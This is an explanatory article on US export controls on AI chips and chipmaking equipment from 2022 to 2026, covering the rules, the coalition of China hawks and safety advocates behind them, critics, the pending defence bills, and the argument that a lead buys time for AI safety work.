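# AI chip export controls as a safety measure, and the charge that they fuel US–China rivalry

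## What the chip controls restrict and how they have changed since 2022

Export controls are government rules that bar companies from selling certain goods abroad or require them to get a licence first. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such rules to the chips that train and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, and to the machines that make those chips, with China as the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers them.

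People who disagree on much else support the controls. Politicians who favour confronting China want to keep AI chips from its armed forces and industry. People who worry most about severe harm from AI itself hope that a lead over China will give American developers time to make their models safe. Critics reply that the controls push China to build its own chip industry and intensify a rivalry that makes AI more dangerous. Much of this argument depends on what the rules cover, which has changed almost every year.

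### Why AI depends on chips that few countries can make

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights using huge amounts of text until the model's predictions improve, and each adjustment takes a great many multiplications and additions. An AI chip does thousands of these at once, compared with a few for an ordinary processor, and the leading developers buy AI chips by the tens of thousands.

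In January 2025, BIS used 10^26 training operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) as its marker for the most powerful models. Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, lists a top speed of just under 10^15 operations a second for its H100 chip. At that speed, one H100 would need about 3,200 years to complete the training run, and 20,000 of them would need about two months. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from their memory or from one another. For that reason, BIS has at times regulated memory speed and the links between chips as well as raw speed.

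*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that two countries, in practice the United States and China, control about 90 percent of the computing power, or "compute", used to develop and run frontier systems. By its estimate, staying at the frontier costs between 2 and 3.5 times as much every year as it did the year before.

Few companies can make advanced AI chips. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design them but own no chip factories, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of their advanced products. South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC depends on machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns. A handful of governments can therefore block access to the chips by restricting one part of the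 supply chain.

The "foreign direct product rule" extends US export controls along this chain to certain foreign goods made with American technology. A chip shipped from a Taiwanese factory to a data centre in Malaysia may therefore need a US licence even if it never enters the United States.

### The chip rules from 2022 to early 2026

The first rule, which BIS released on 7 October 2022, controlled advanced chips, computers containing them and supercomputers (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Sellers needed a licence to send China any chip that had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second in exchanging data with other chips. BIS would presume that licence applications should be denied. The rule covered Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training. Because the rule applied only to chips that met both thresholds,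 Nvidia slowed the links on its chips without reducing their processing speed, and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800.

The processing score became what the rules now call total processing performance, or TPP. BIS defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second. The factor of two counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, as Nvidia's published speeds already do. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, roughly 15,800. Multiplying by bit length stops a designer from raising or lowering the score by switching to shorter numbers, because a chip that works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers gets the same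 TPP for both.

In October 2023 BIS closed the gap that had left the A800 and H800 uncontrolled. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence whatever the speed of their links to other chips. BIS also added a measure of performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area, to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power from many smaller chips. It extended the licence requirement to companies headquartered in China, wherever they took delivery. The changes took effect on 17 November 2023, according to the law firm summary *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2023).

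Nvidia designed around the new limits too, with the H20. Its TPP is 2,368, just below a threshold of 2,400, and its performance density is also below the limits. But its memory is fast, which matters a great deal when a trained model answers users' questions.

The next rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), was far broader. Issued in the last week of the Biden administration and usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, it would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that the rule would have imposed a similar requirement on the weights of closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations. The United States and 18 allies and partners formed a favoured group, which the law firm Hogan Lovells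 says included Germany, Japan and Taiwan. Most other countries would have faced limits on how many chips they could buy, and China would have remained shut out. Some buyers would also have had to promise not to rent out computing power beyond the favoured group.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of this. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. It had no replacement ready, and the rule stayed on the books, unenforced, for another eighteen months.

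In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that its H20 chip now needed a licence for export to China, citing the risk that it would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to 5.5 billion dollars. In July Nvidia reported that officials had promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to hand the government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China. BIS needed no new public rule for any of these steps, so a company planning a product for China had little basis for predicting whether it could sell it.

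In December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, its second-best AI chip, in return for a payment to the US government (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). BIS (2026) put this into effect with a rule published on 15 January, which moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Shipments to China may not exceed half the volume shipped to American customers, and BIS also asks for checks that the Chinese buyer will not give unauthorised users remote access.

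This was a large change. The H200's TPP is more than six times that of the H20, which the government had hesitated over a few months earlier, and more than three times the score that triggered the original ban. The figures below are calculated from the chipmakers' published speeds.

| Chip | Trillions of 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Treatment for sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 2,368 | Below the 2023 thresholds; licence required from April 2025 |
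| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 4,992 | Licence required from October 2022 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | about 990 | about 15,800 | Presumption of denial until January 2026, then case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 1,310 | about 20,900 | Presumption of denial until January 2026, then case by case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell generation) | about 2,250 | about 36,000 | Presumption of denial |

The abandoned Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement to a different part of the regulations. Once BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the 2023 requirement still applied to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). "D:5" is the regulators' label for the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia,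 Iran and North Korea.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

All of these rules governed the delivery of chips, so a Chinese company could still rent time on chips that stayed in someone else's data centre. Many did so through the mid-2020s, a practice known as remote access. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as data centres there began to serve Chinese customers.

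BIS announced a rule targeting remote access to GPUs in a release dated 15 November 2026 and filed the text for public inspection the next day. The rule took effect when the Federal Register published it on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because it is an "interim final" rule, it is already binding while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027.

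Its main provision requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will give companies from China or another D:5 country access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is equivalent to about 330 of the newer B200 chips, or about 750 H100s or H200s, the figure that TechCrunch published and The Vanguard USA (2026) repeated. Running continuously, 750 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, so a company that kept to one site below the threshold could not train a model that needs that much computation in any useful time. It could still adapt smaller models or run them for customers.

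Operators cannot avoid the rule by splitting the chips between buildings, because the count covers "linked" data centres that share work over a network. A Chinese company that rented 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators would seem to comply with the rule as worded. The licence requirement also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre in Thailand starts with Thai customers and later switches its machines to a Chinese one, it then needs authorisation, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that this can cover hardware already installed. Data centres that were serving such customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

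BIS will judge these applications case by case, so the rule restricts renting but doesn't ban it. The rule also exempts compute used only for "commercial recommender systems", which shops and social media companies use to rank products and posts, if the supplier files a report. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the exemption excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software, which rules out chatbots and coding assistants.

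A second provision requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up in China. American companies building in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports monthly what it shipped and to whom. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list. The United Arab Emirates has a separate arrangement that exempts transactions among companies the government has approved in advance (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

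The rule also formally ended the Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide licence requirement, country tiers and control on model weights. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, without which it would lose much of its control over chips from Taiwan. It also kept the case-by-case route for sending chips of the H200's class to China. A Chinese company can therefore apply under one provision to have H200s delivered to Shanghai, while a data-centre operator in Johor, Malaysia, applies under another to rent it the same type of chip.

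Lawyers have objected most to BIS's claim that the 2023 rule already covered some of these rentals. BIS says the rule applied to chips exported "for an entity" from China, including those in a data centre where one Chinese company remotely used more than half of the compute. It has advised companies that read the rule more narrowly to report themselves. BIS's position is hard to reconcile with its earlier guidance, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that selling computing capacity fell outside the regulations because "the service provider is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology". BIS had also supported a bill in Congress to give it power over remote access, which suggests it did not believe it already had that power.

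### Controls on chipmaking equipment

Because a country that cannot buy chips may try to make them, separate controls cover chipmaking equipment. The October 2022 rule restricted both chips and equipment. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2023), which represents American chip companies, summarised the rule's aim as limiting the development and production in China of certain chips and chipmaking equipment. BIS required licences for tools sent to Chinese factories that made processors of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or better (a smaller number means a more advanced process), or memory chips beyond set limits. It also barred American engineers from helping such factories without a licence.

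Since 2023, BIS has issued the equipment controls as a separate rule. In December 2024 it added tools to the list, extended US jurisdiction to more foreign-made tools, and imposed controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need beside the processor. This memory is a component rather than a machine, but China had been buying it abroad for its own AI chips, so restricting it served the same purpose as the equipment controls.

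The United States cannot control chipmaking equipment alone, because ASML is Dutch and several other leading toolmakers are Japanese. The Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls in 2023, but these do not fully match the American ones, and members of Congress have pressed for closer alignment.

Restrictions on chip sales limit what Chinese developers can use this year, while restrictions on chipmaking equipment limit how many chips Chinese factories can make several years from now, and so how soon China could do without foreign chips. The reversals over the H20 and H200 applied only to finished chips and left the equipment rules in place.

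### The official purpose

On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained the reasoning in a speech in Washington. He said the United States had for years been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in key technologies, but that this was no longer enough for advanced chips, where the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as the technologies that would matter most in the coming decade, and credited advances in computing with driving "advanced military modernization efforts".

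The rules share a national security justification. BIS (2023) justified the equipment controls by the need to hinder military modernisation in China and other embargoed countries, and by China's human rights violations. BIS (2026) presented the remote-access rule as a way to keep foreign actors from exploiting sensitive technology "in ways that threaten U.S. national security". The rule that allowed the H200 into China also cited "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". Officials have used this justification both for selling chips and for refusing to sell them, because they disagree on whether America leads by keeping its chips at home or by having the world depend on them.

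None of these measures officially aimed at AI safety, in the sense of preventing accidents, loss of human control or mass-casualty misuse. The Diffusion Rule came closest. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025), BIS meant it to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying those who accepted "certain safety and security mitigations". But its conditions for data centres were mostly about guarding chips and weights against theft and diversion. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law, separately from the chip rules, to restrict access to finished models. It ordered Anthropic, an American developer, to obtain licences before giving any foreigner its two most advanced models, ostensibly because of what they could do in a cyberattack, and Anthropic briefly had to withdraw them everywhere. BIS has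 never made the chip controls depend on how American developers use the lead that the controls are supposed to protect.

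## Who backs the controls and what each group wants from them

China hawks and safety advocates have testified for the same chip policies, and one prominent pair co-wrote an article, but they want different things from an American lead. Few supporters of the controls have asked BIS to attach a condition on how American developers use that lead.

### China hawks

Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, chairs the China programme at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line against America's adversaries. On 14 January 2026, a day before BIS published the rule that opened the way for H200 sales to China, he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the chip would strengthen China's nuclear weapons, cyber operations, drones, biological warfare and surveillance. In the foundation's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against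 the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), he also argued that Chinese companies with better chips would take customers from American ones and put hundreds of billions of dollars of investment at risk. He asked Congress to reverse the H200 decision, close the loopholes through which China buys or rents compute, and press allies to match American equipment rules.

Pottinger never raised the possibility that an AI system might escape its developers' control, and he did not say what American companies should do with a lead beyond keeping it. He spoke of biological warfare by the Chinese armed forces, whereas safety advocates who use the same words usually mean a small group getting help from a chatbot.

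Other hawks make similar arguments, some with more weight on human rights. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the top Democrat on the House committee on China, told Semafor (*Uncommon Bonds*, 2025) that Beijing wanted the best chips for its military, its surveillance state and its persecution of the Uyghurs. He and the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, had urged the Commerce Department to go ahead with the AI Diffusion Rule. David Feith, a former Trump official who works at the conservative Hudson Institute, presented the controls to the Senate Banking Committee as a way to preserve American technological, economic and security advantages (*AI and the American Dream*, 2026). Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, compared chip sales in his testimony with selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race (Bloomberg Law, *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter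 AI Export Controls Against China*, 2026).

Opposition to the controls is also bipartisan. In January 2025, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Maria Cantwell, the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee, jointly warned the Biden administration that strict limits would cede ground to China.

### Anthropic and the unipolar world

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has campaigned for the controls harder than any other frontier developer. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the case with Pottinger, a China hawk, in a *Wall Street Journal* article of 6 January 2025, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025). They told the incoming administration that AI would probably be smarter than Nobel prize winners in most sciences by 2027, and that such systems could complete work that takes people months or years, including designing weapons.

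Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks and apparently cost much less to train. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent, and many people concluded that the controls had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success made the controls more important.

Amodei argued that when a company finds a way to train an equally good model for half the cost, it spends the same amount or more on a better model. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold each year. DeepSeek had roughly matched American models that were seven to ten months older, so its much lower cost was about what the trend predicted. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips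 and tens of billions of dollars. American companies would certainly have those chips. China could smuggle a billion dollars' worth, he argued, but it would struggle to hide a hundred billion, and Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, could not fill the gap soon.

From this Amodei drew two possible futures. If China obtained millions of chips, the world would be "bipolar", with powerful AI on both sides. He thought even an equal contest would favour Beijing, because China has a large industrial base and could direct more talent and money to military uses. If China could not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, and only the United States and its allies would have the best systems. Since AI systems may eventually help build better AI systems, he wrote, a temporary lead might become a lasting one. He wanted that outcome, and he wanted a ban on the H20,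 which was still legal to sell at the time.

The argument depends heavily on that last step. If costs fall as fast as Amodei estimates, a country with a quarter of America's compute would reach the same ability about a year later, provided its engineers kept up with new methods. Controls would then delay China rather than shut it out, and the delay would become a permanent advantage only if AI improved itself fast enough for the leader to pull away. Many safety researchers fear this process because people might not be able to supervise it. Amodei called a lasting advantage possible but did not discuss this danger. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* also objected that the world has more options than an American AI dystopia and a Chinese one.

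The threat the essay describes is an authoritarian state with powerful AI. It does not claim that a lead would give more time to make AI safe, which may surprise readers who know Anthropic as a safety company. In a footnote, Amodei said the goal was to prevent military dominance while letting everyone, including people in China, share the benefits in science and medicine, but he did not explain how a country without the chips would share in them.

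Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security and a former member of Sullivan's staff in the Biden White House, kept the same emphasis in the company's Senate testimony that December. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), he called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor under American control that could let China close the gap, and he repeated Sullivan's goal of "as large of a lead as possible". Safety appears in one of his four recommendations. He noted that the leading Chinese developers generally do not publish tests for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) or say how they stop people misusing models for biological or cyber attacks. He proposed a voluntary standard shared with allies, which he expected to make them prefer American models.

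By late 2026 the company was giving safety more prominence in its case for controls. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on Amodei's proposal of 30 November, he asked Congress to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to end remote access from there. He paired these requests with a call for mandatory testing of advanced models in the United States, and argued that tighter controls would give American companies room to develop models more carefully. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable new model to help build the next one, which would slow the process that his 2025 essay relied on for a lasting lead.

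### Safety organisations and researchers

Several groups with safety aims supported chip controls before Anthropic did. Jason Matheny, who now runs the research organisation RAND, previously worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. In September 2020 he urged the House Budget Committee to support multilateral controls on chipmaking equipment. Saif Khan, then at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown University think tank that Matheny founded, told the Senate in March 2021 that such controls would help democracies lead in advanced chips. Khan also recommended working with China to build confidence and avoid a race to the bottom on safety, a combination few hawks would accept.

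Both men mostly made the case to Congress in terms of American and democratic leadership. We can't tell from their testimony whether they shared the hawks' concerns or chose the reasons most likely to persuade Congress.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose president is the former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, lobbies for AI safety rules at home as well as tighter chip controls. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster scientific and technological progress, is more an ally on chips than a safety organisation. It argued in late 2025 that sales of better chips would shrink America's advantage in total compute. These groups and the hawks both opposed the administration's sales decisions. In July 2025 twenty former officials and security experts, including Pottinger, wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, asking him to reverse the decision to let Nvidia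 sell the H20. When Trump allowed H200 sales at the end of that year, opponents turned to Congress. In February 2026 Amodei met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee and then its leading Democrat, Elizabeth Warren. Warren announced after the meeting that she and the Republican Jim Banks would introduce a bill against such sales, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026).

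### The other frontier developers

OpenAI was late to support the bills. According to Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China*, unnamed sources told Bloomberg in November 2026 that the company had privately expressed support for tighter controls to lawmakers. Only weeks earlier, Politico had described OpenAI as growing quieter on the subject. Its public policy paper on building data centres, however, makes the safety case more plainly than Amodei's 2025 essay did, arguing that an American advantage in chips lets developers pace their work responsibly and gives the United States and its allies more time for safety standards, oversight and international coordination. The same paper asks for more American data centres, which OpenAI needs for its business.

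The positions of Google, Meta and xAI are less clear. In a March 2025 submission to the White House, Google supported the security goals of the controls but objected that the Diffusion Rule put a disproportionate burden on American cloud providers, of which it is one of the largest. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has spoken more about models than chips; he argued in 2024 that keeping American models closed would not stop China from getting them. Press accounts of the November lobbying do not report a position on the bills from Meta or Elon Musk's xAI.

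### The three bills in the defence package

Congress has since turned much of the coalition's programme into three bills, which their sponsors want to attach to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that authorises military spending.

| Bill | Leading sponsors | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Jim Banks (Republican), Elizabeth Warren (Democrat) | Blocks sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, gives Congress a larger say over changes to the rules, and restricts remote access |
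| Chip Security Act | Bill Huizenga (Republican), Bill Foster (Democrat) | Directs the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Presses allies to match US limits on chipmaking equipment, and extends US controls to foreign companies if talks fail |

A scandal gave the bills their momentum. On 29 October 2026 the *New York Times* reported that US intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and large Nvidia customer, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Beijing calls the espionage claim unfounded. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Huang admitted the affair, resigned, and returned eleven days later after Trump pressed the board. The roundup also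 describes licensing records that a House committee chairman released on 19 November. They show that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, more than seventeen times the 50,000 chips that Amodei's essay attributed to DeepSeek. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 sales to China.

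On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to give the consent the bills needed to enter the final defence package. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that negotiators expected to release the text within days. Both houses still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it, though Congress has passed a defence authorisation every year for half a century. A year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, had kept the GAIN AI Act, a related measure that would have let American companies buy AI chips before Chinese ones could, out of that year's package. The odds looked better this time, and Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 percent in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress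 eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

The drafts changed during negotiations. The White House contributed language on overseas data centres to the OVERWATCH Act but had not endorsed any of the bills by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Lau and colleagues described a version that permanently banned selling China the most advanced chips, while Eastland, a few days later, described a ban of at least 18 months. Negotiators also softened the MATCH Act. An earlier text would have stopped ASML and other toolmakers from servicing restricted machines in China, while the later one requires them to get American permission.

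Some safety advocates think the Chip Security Act is too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a LessWrong post, Rehman (2026) criticises the version that a House committee approved in March. That version lets the Commerce Department choose among several tracking methods, including "periodic" inspections of data centres. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can move smuggled chips beforehand, so Rehman wants random or short-notice visits like those for nuclear sites. The bill also gives the department up to a year to impose the tracking requirement. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the point about notice does not depend on it.

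In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman argued against the chip bills by recalling his 1998 vote to put satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign companies responded by building satellites without American parts, and he expects the chip bills to help Huawei in a similar way. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of weaponising trade and damaging supply chains.

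### Where the coalition divides

The controls' backers agree on limiting China's access to chips but disagree about most of what should follow. Trump has used the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules on American AI companies, while Amodei uses the size of the American lead to argue for stricter ones. A hawk can accept either position because neither changes what China may buy, but the choice matters a great deal to a safety advocate, because companies that use their lead to go faster gain no extra time for safety work.

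Safety advocates also disagree about which domestic AI policies to ask for. A draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices leaked in October 2026. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, wrote that the company, known for promoting safety, was on the defensive. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that the draft would override state AI laws without setting a strong enough federal standard. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered that the company wanted any override to be narrow and would revise the text.

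Supporters of the controls also differ on talks with Beijing. Chhabra told the Senate that the Chinese Communist Party seeks dominance and has no interest in coexistence, which leaves little to negotiate. OpenAI's policy paper, by contrast, lists international coordination among the things a lead gives America time to do. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Senate Democrats including Warren and the minority leader, Chuck Schumer, held a news conference to press Trump on export controls (Roll Call, *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet*, 2026).

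### The charge of hidden influence

Left-wing critics give a less flattering account of how the safety camp and the hawks came together. Longtermism is the view that protecting the distant future, above all by preventing human extinction, is one of the most important things people can do. It developed alongside effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. In Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), Jacob Davis cited public documents to argue that longtermists were "key players" in the October 2022 rule. A later Jacobin article, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), accused the Biden White House of giving effective altruist think tanks easy access.

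Davis gives good evidence that advocates of the controls had access to government. Matheny worked on technology and national security at the White House in 2021 and 2022, and Khan joined the National Security Council staff in April 2021. Both had publicly recommended controls on chip technology before taking those jobs. Kevin Wolf, another advocate Davis names, oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department until 2017 and became a fellow at Khan's former think tank in 2022.

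The documents give much less evidence on whether these people changed the outcome. Davis cites a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, on which Matheny served, recommending that America stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. But that is close to the strategy Sullivan declared insufficient three weeks before the rule came out, so the administration went further than the commission had asked. Davis also reads the rule's focus on supercomputers as a sign of longtermist worry about AI, but the passage he quotes is about nuclear weapons, missiles and surveillance, which are traditional subjects of export control. The first Trump administration had already restricted sales to Huawei and to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, and had pressed the Netherlands to withhold ASML's most advanced machines.

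Phenomenal World (2025) argues instead that Biden's advisers used rivalry with China to win support for expensive industrial policy after Congress blocked much of his social programme. Both accounts can be partly true. Longtermists probably helped shape a policy that had powerful support without them, and Davis himself ends by claiming only that they approve of the rule.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum disputed one of his labels. One commented on *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, a post about the article, that Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired the commission, had expressed concern about AI without being a longtermist. The forum member who shared the article found it uncomfortable because effective altruists want both to make AI safe and to avoid a war between great powers, and chip controls may serve the first aim at the expense of the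 second. Some safety researchers, including Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, go further and treat the idea of an AI race with China as a danger in itself. Safety advocates seem more often uneasy about the language that comes with the controls than opposed to the controls outright.

### Commercial interests on both sides

Critics now target companies more often than philosophers. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026) accuses Silicon Valley of using fear of China to escape democratic control. Stokel-Walker's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (2026) points out that the big American developers are warning of danger just as they lose business to cheaper Chinese models that anyone can download.

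Anthropic stands to gain from the controls because Chinese companies with fewer chips will struggle to train competing models and to serve them cheaply. A measure like the GAIN AI Act would also have given American developers priority in buying chips. Anthropic complains that Chinese rivals train on Claude's answers without permission, a practice known as distillation, and it cited this in July 2026 when asking for tighter controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

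Chhabra replies that Anthropic has put national security ahead of its near-term profit. In September 2025 it stopped serving majority-Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, and it says no other frontier developer had gone so far. Anthropic lost customers, but the ban also made distillation harder, so it is poor evidence about motives. The better evidence is that Anthropic has asked for rules that would bind itself, such as the mandatory tests and the waiting period, though the fight over its draft bill shows that others doubt how tightly those rules would bind it. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) first reported that the company also left the Information Technology Industry Council, a large trade association, in September 2026 in a dispute over chips. A company can believe an argument that also makes it money, so the argument has to be judged on other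 grounds.

The same goes for Nvidia, which has far more direct revenue at stake. Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, say the controls weaken American competitiveness and help Chinese suppliers. Nvidia earned 2.4 billion dollars from sales of less advanced chips to China and the surrounding region in the three months to October 2026, even though its best products were banned there. At the hearing on 3 December, Senator Banks said Nvidia had spent 5 million dollars lobbying against the GAIN AI Act. ASML, which makes chipmaking equipment, expects China to provide about a fifth of its revenue this year.

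Nvidia has become more accommodating as its Chinese data-centre business has shrunk. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the company's August figure for that revenue was close to zero. On 30 November, three days before Huang faced the Senate, Nvidia said it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its chip-tracking software. An industry group it belongs to had called this kind of technology untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia also signalled that it might accept government limits on sales to America's adversaries.

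## How a technological lead is supposed to buy time for safety

In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Amodei wanted a lead over China as protection against an authoritarian state with powerful AI. In early February he gave a different reason, the dangers of the AI that Americans themselves build, and this has become the main safety argument for the chip controls.

### The buffer argument

Jordan Schneider, who hosts the podcast ChinaTalk, asked Amodei how someone who had warned for years about an AI race had come to support export controls. Amodei replied that a race still worried him, especially one in which the United States and China were level at every stage, because AI's economic and military value would then give both countries good reason to press on whatever the danger. He also thought a level race would block safety laws at home. Opponents say that China would jump ahead if the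 United States slowed its companies, an objection he called "absolutely correct".

Amodei said that without a lead over China, the United States would have to worry both that China's AI systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate. With a lead, it could protect itself from both dangers. If it were two years ahead, it might spend six months making its own systems safe and still be eighteen months ahead. He offered this as his best guess and added that it might not work out.

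The plan works only if the controls slow Chinese developers, the Americans use the time they gain for safety work, and that work makes AI safer. Amodei's example shows only how time spent on safety reduces the lead, and it assumes the rival keeps working at its usual speed. In that case, a developer that stops for six months loses six months of its lead, and so does one that runs at half speed for a year, because it does only half a year's work. Each month of development given up for safety shortens the lead by a month, whether the developer stops or slows down.

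Six months may not be enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to reduce misalignment. Two years would use up the entire lead he had imagined in 2025. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reported that Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows. That limit is one reason his plan ends with an attempt to coordinate with China, since neither country would lose its position if both observed the delay.

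A one-month slowdown might also shorten the lead by less than a month. mtslive's *America First* suggests that if American companies slowed down together, open models elsewhere would probably slow too, because they partly follow American ones. It adds that companies could publish new capabilities more slowly without slowing their internal work much. mtslive called all this speculation. Publishing more slowly would preserve the lead but do little for safety, because a model can cause harm before its developer releases it.

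Amodei told Schneider that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but that the critical period would come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. On that timeline, the buffer has to last only until then. If powerful AI arrives much later than he expects, China may have its own chips by the time a lead matters most.

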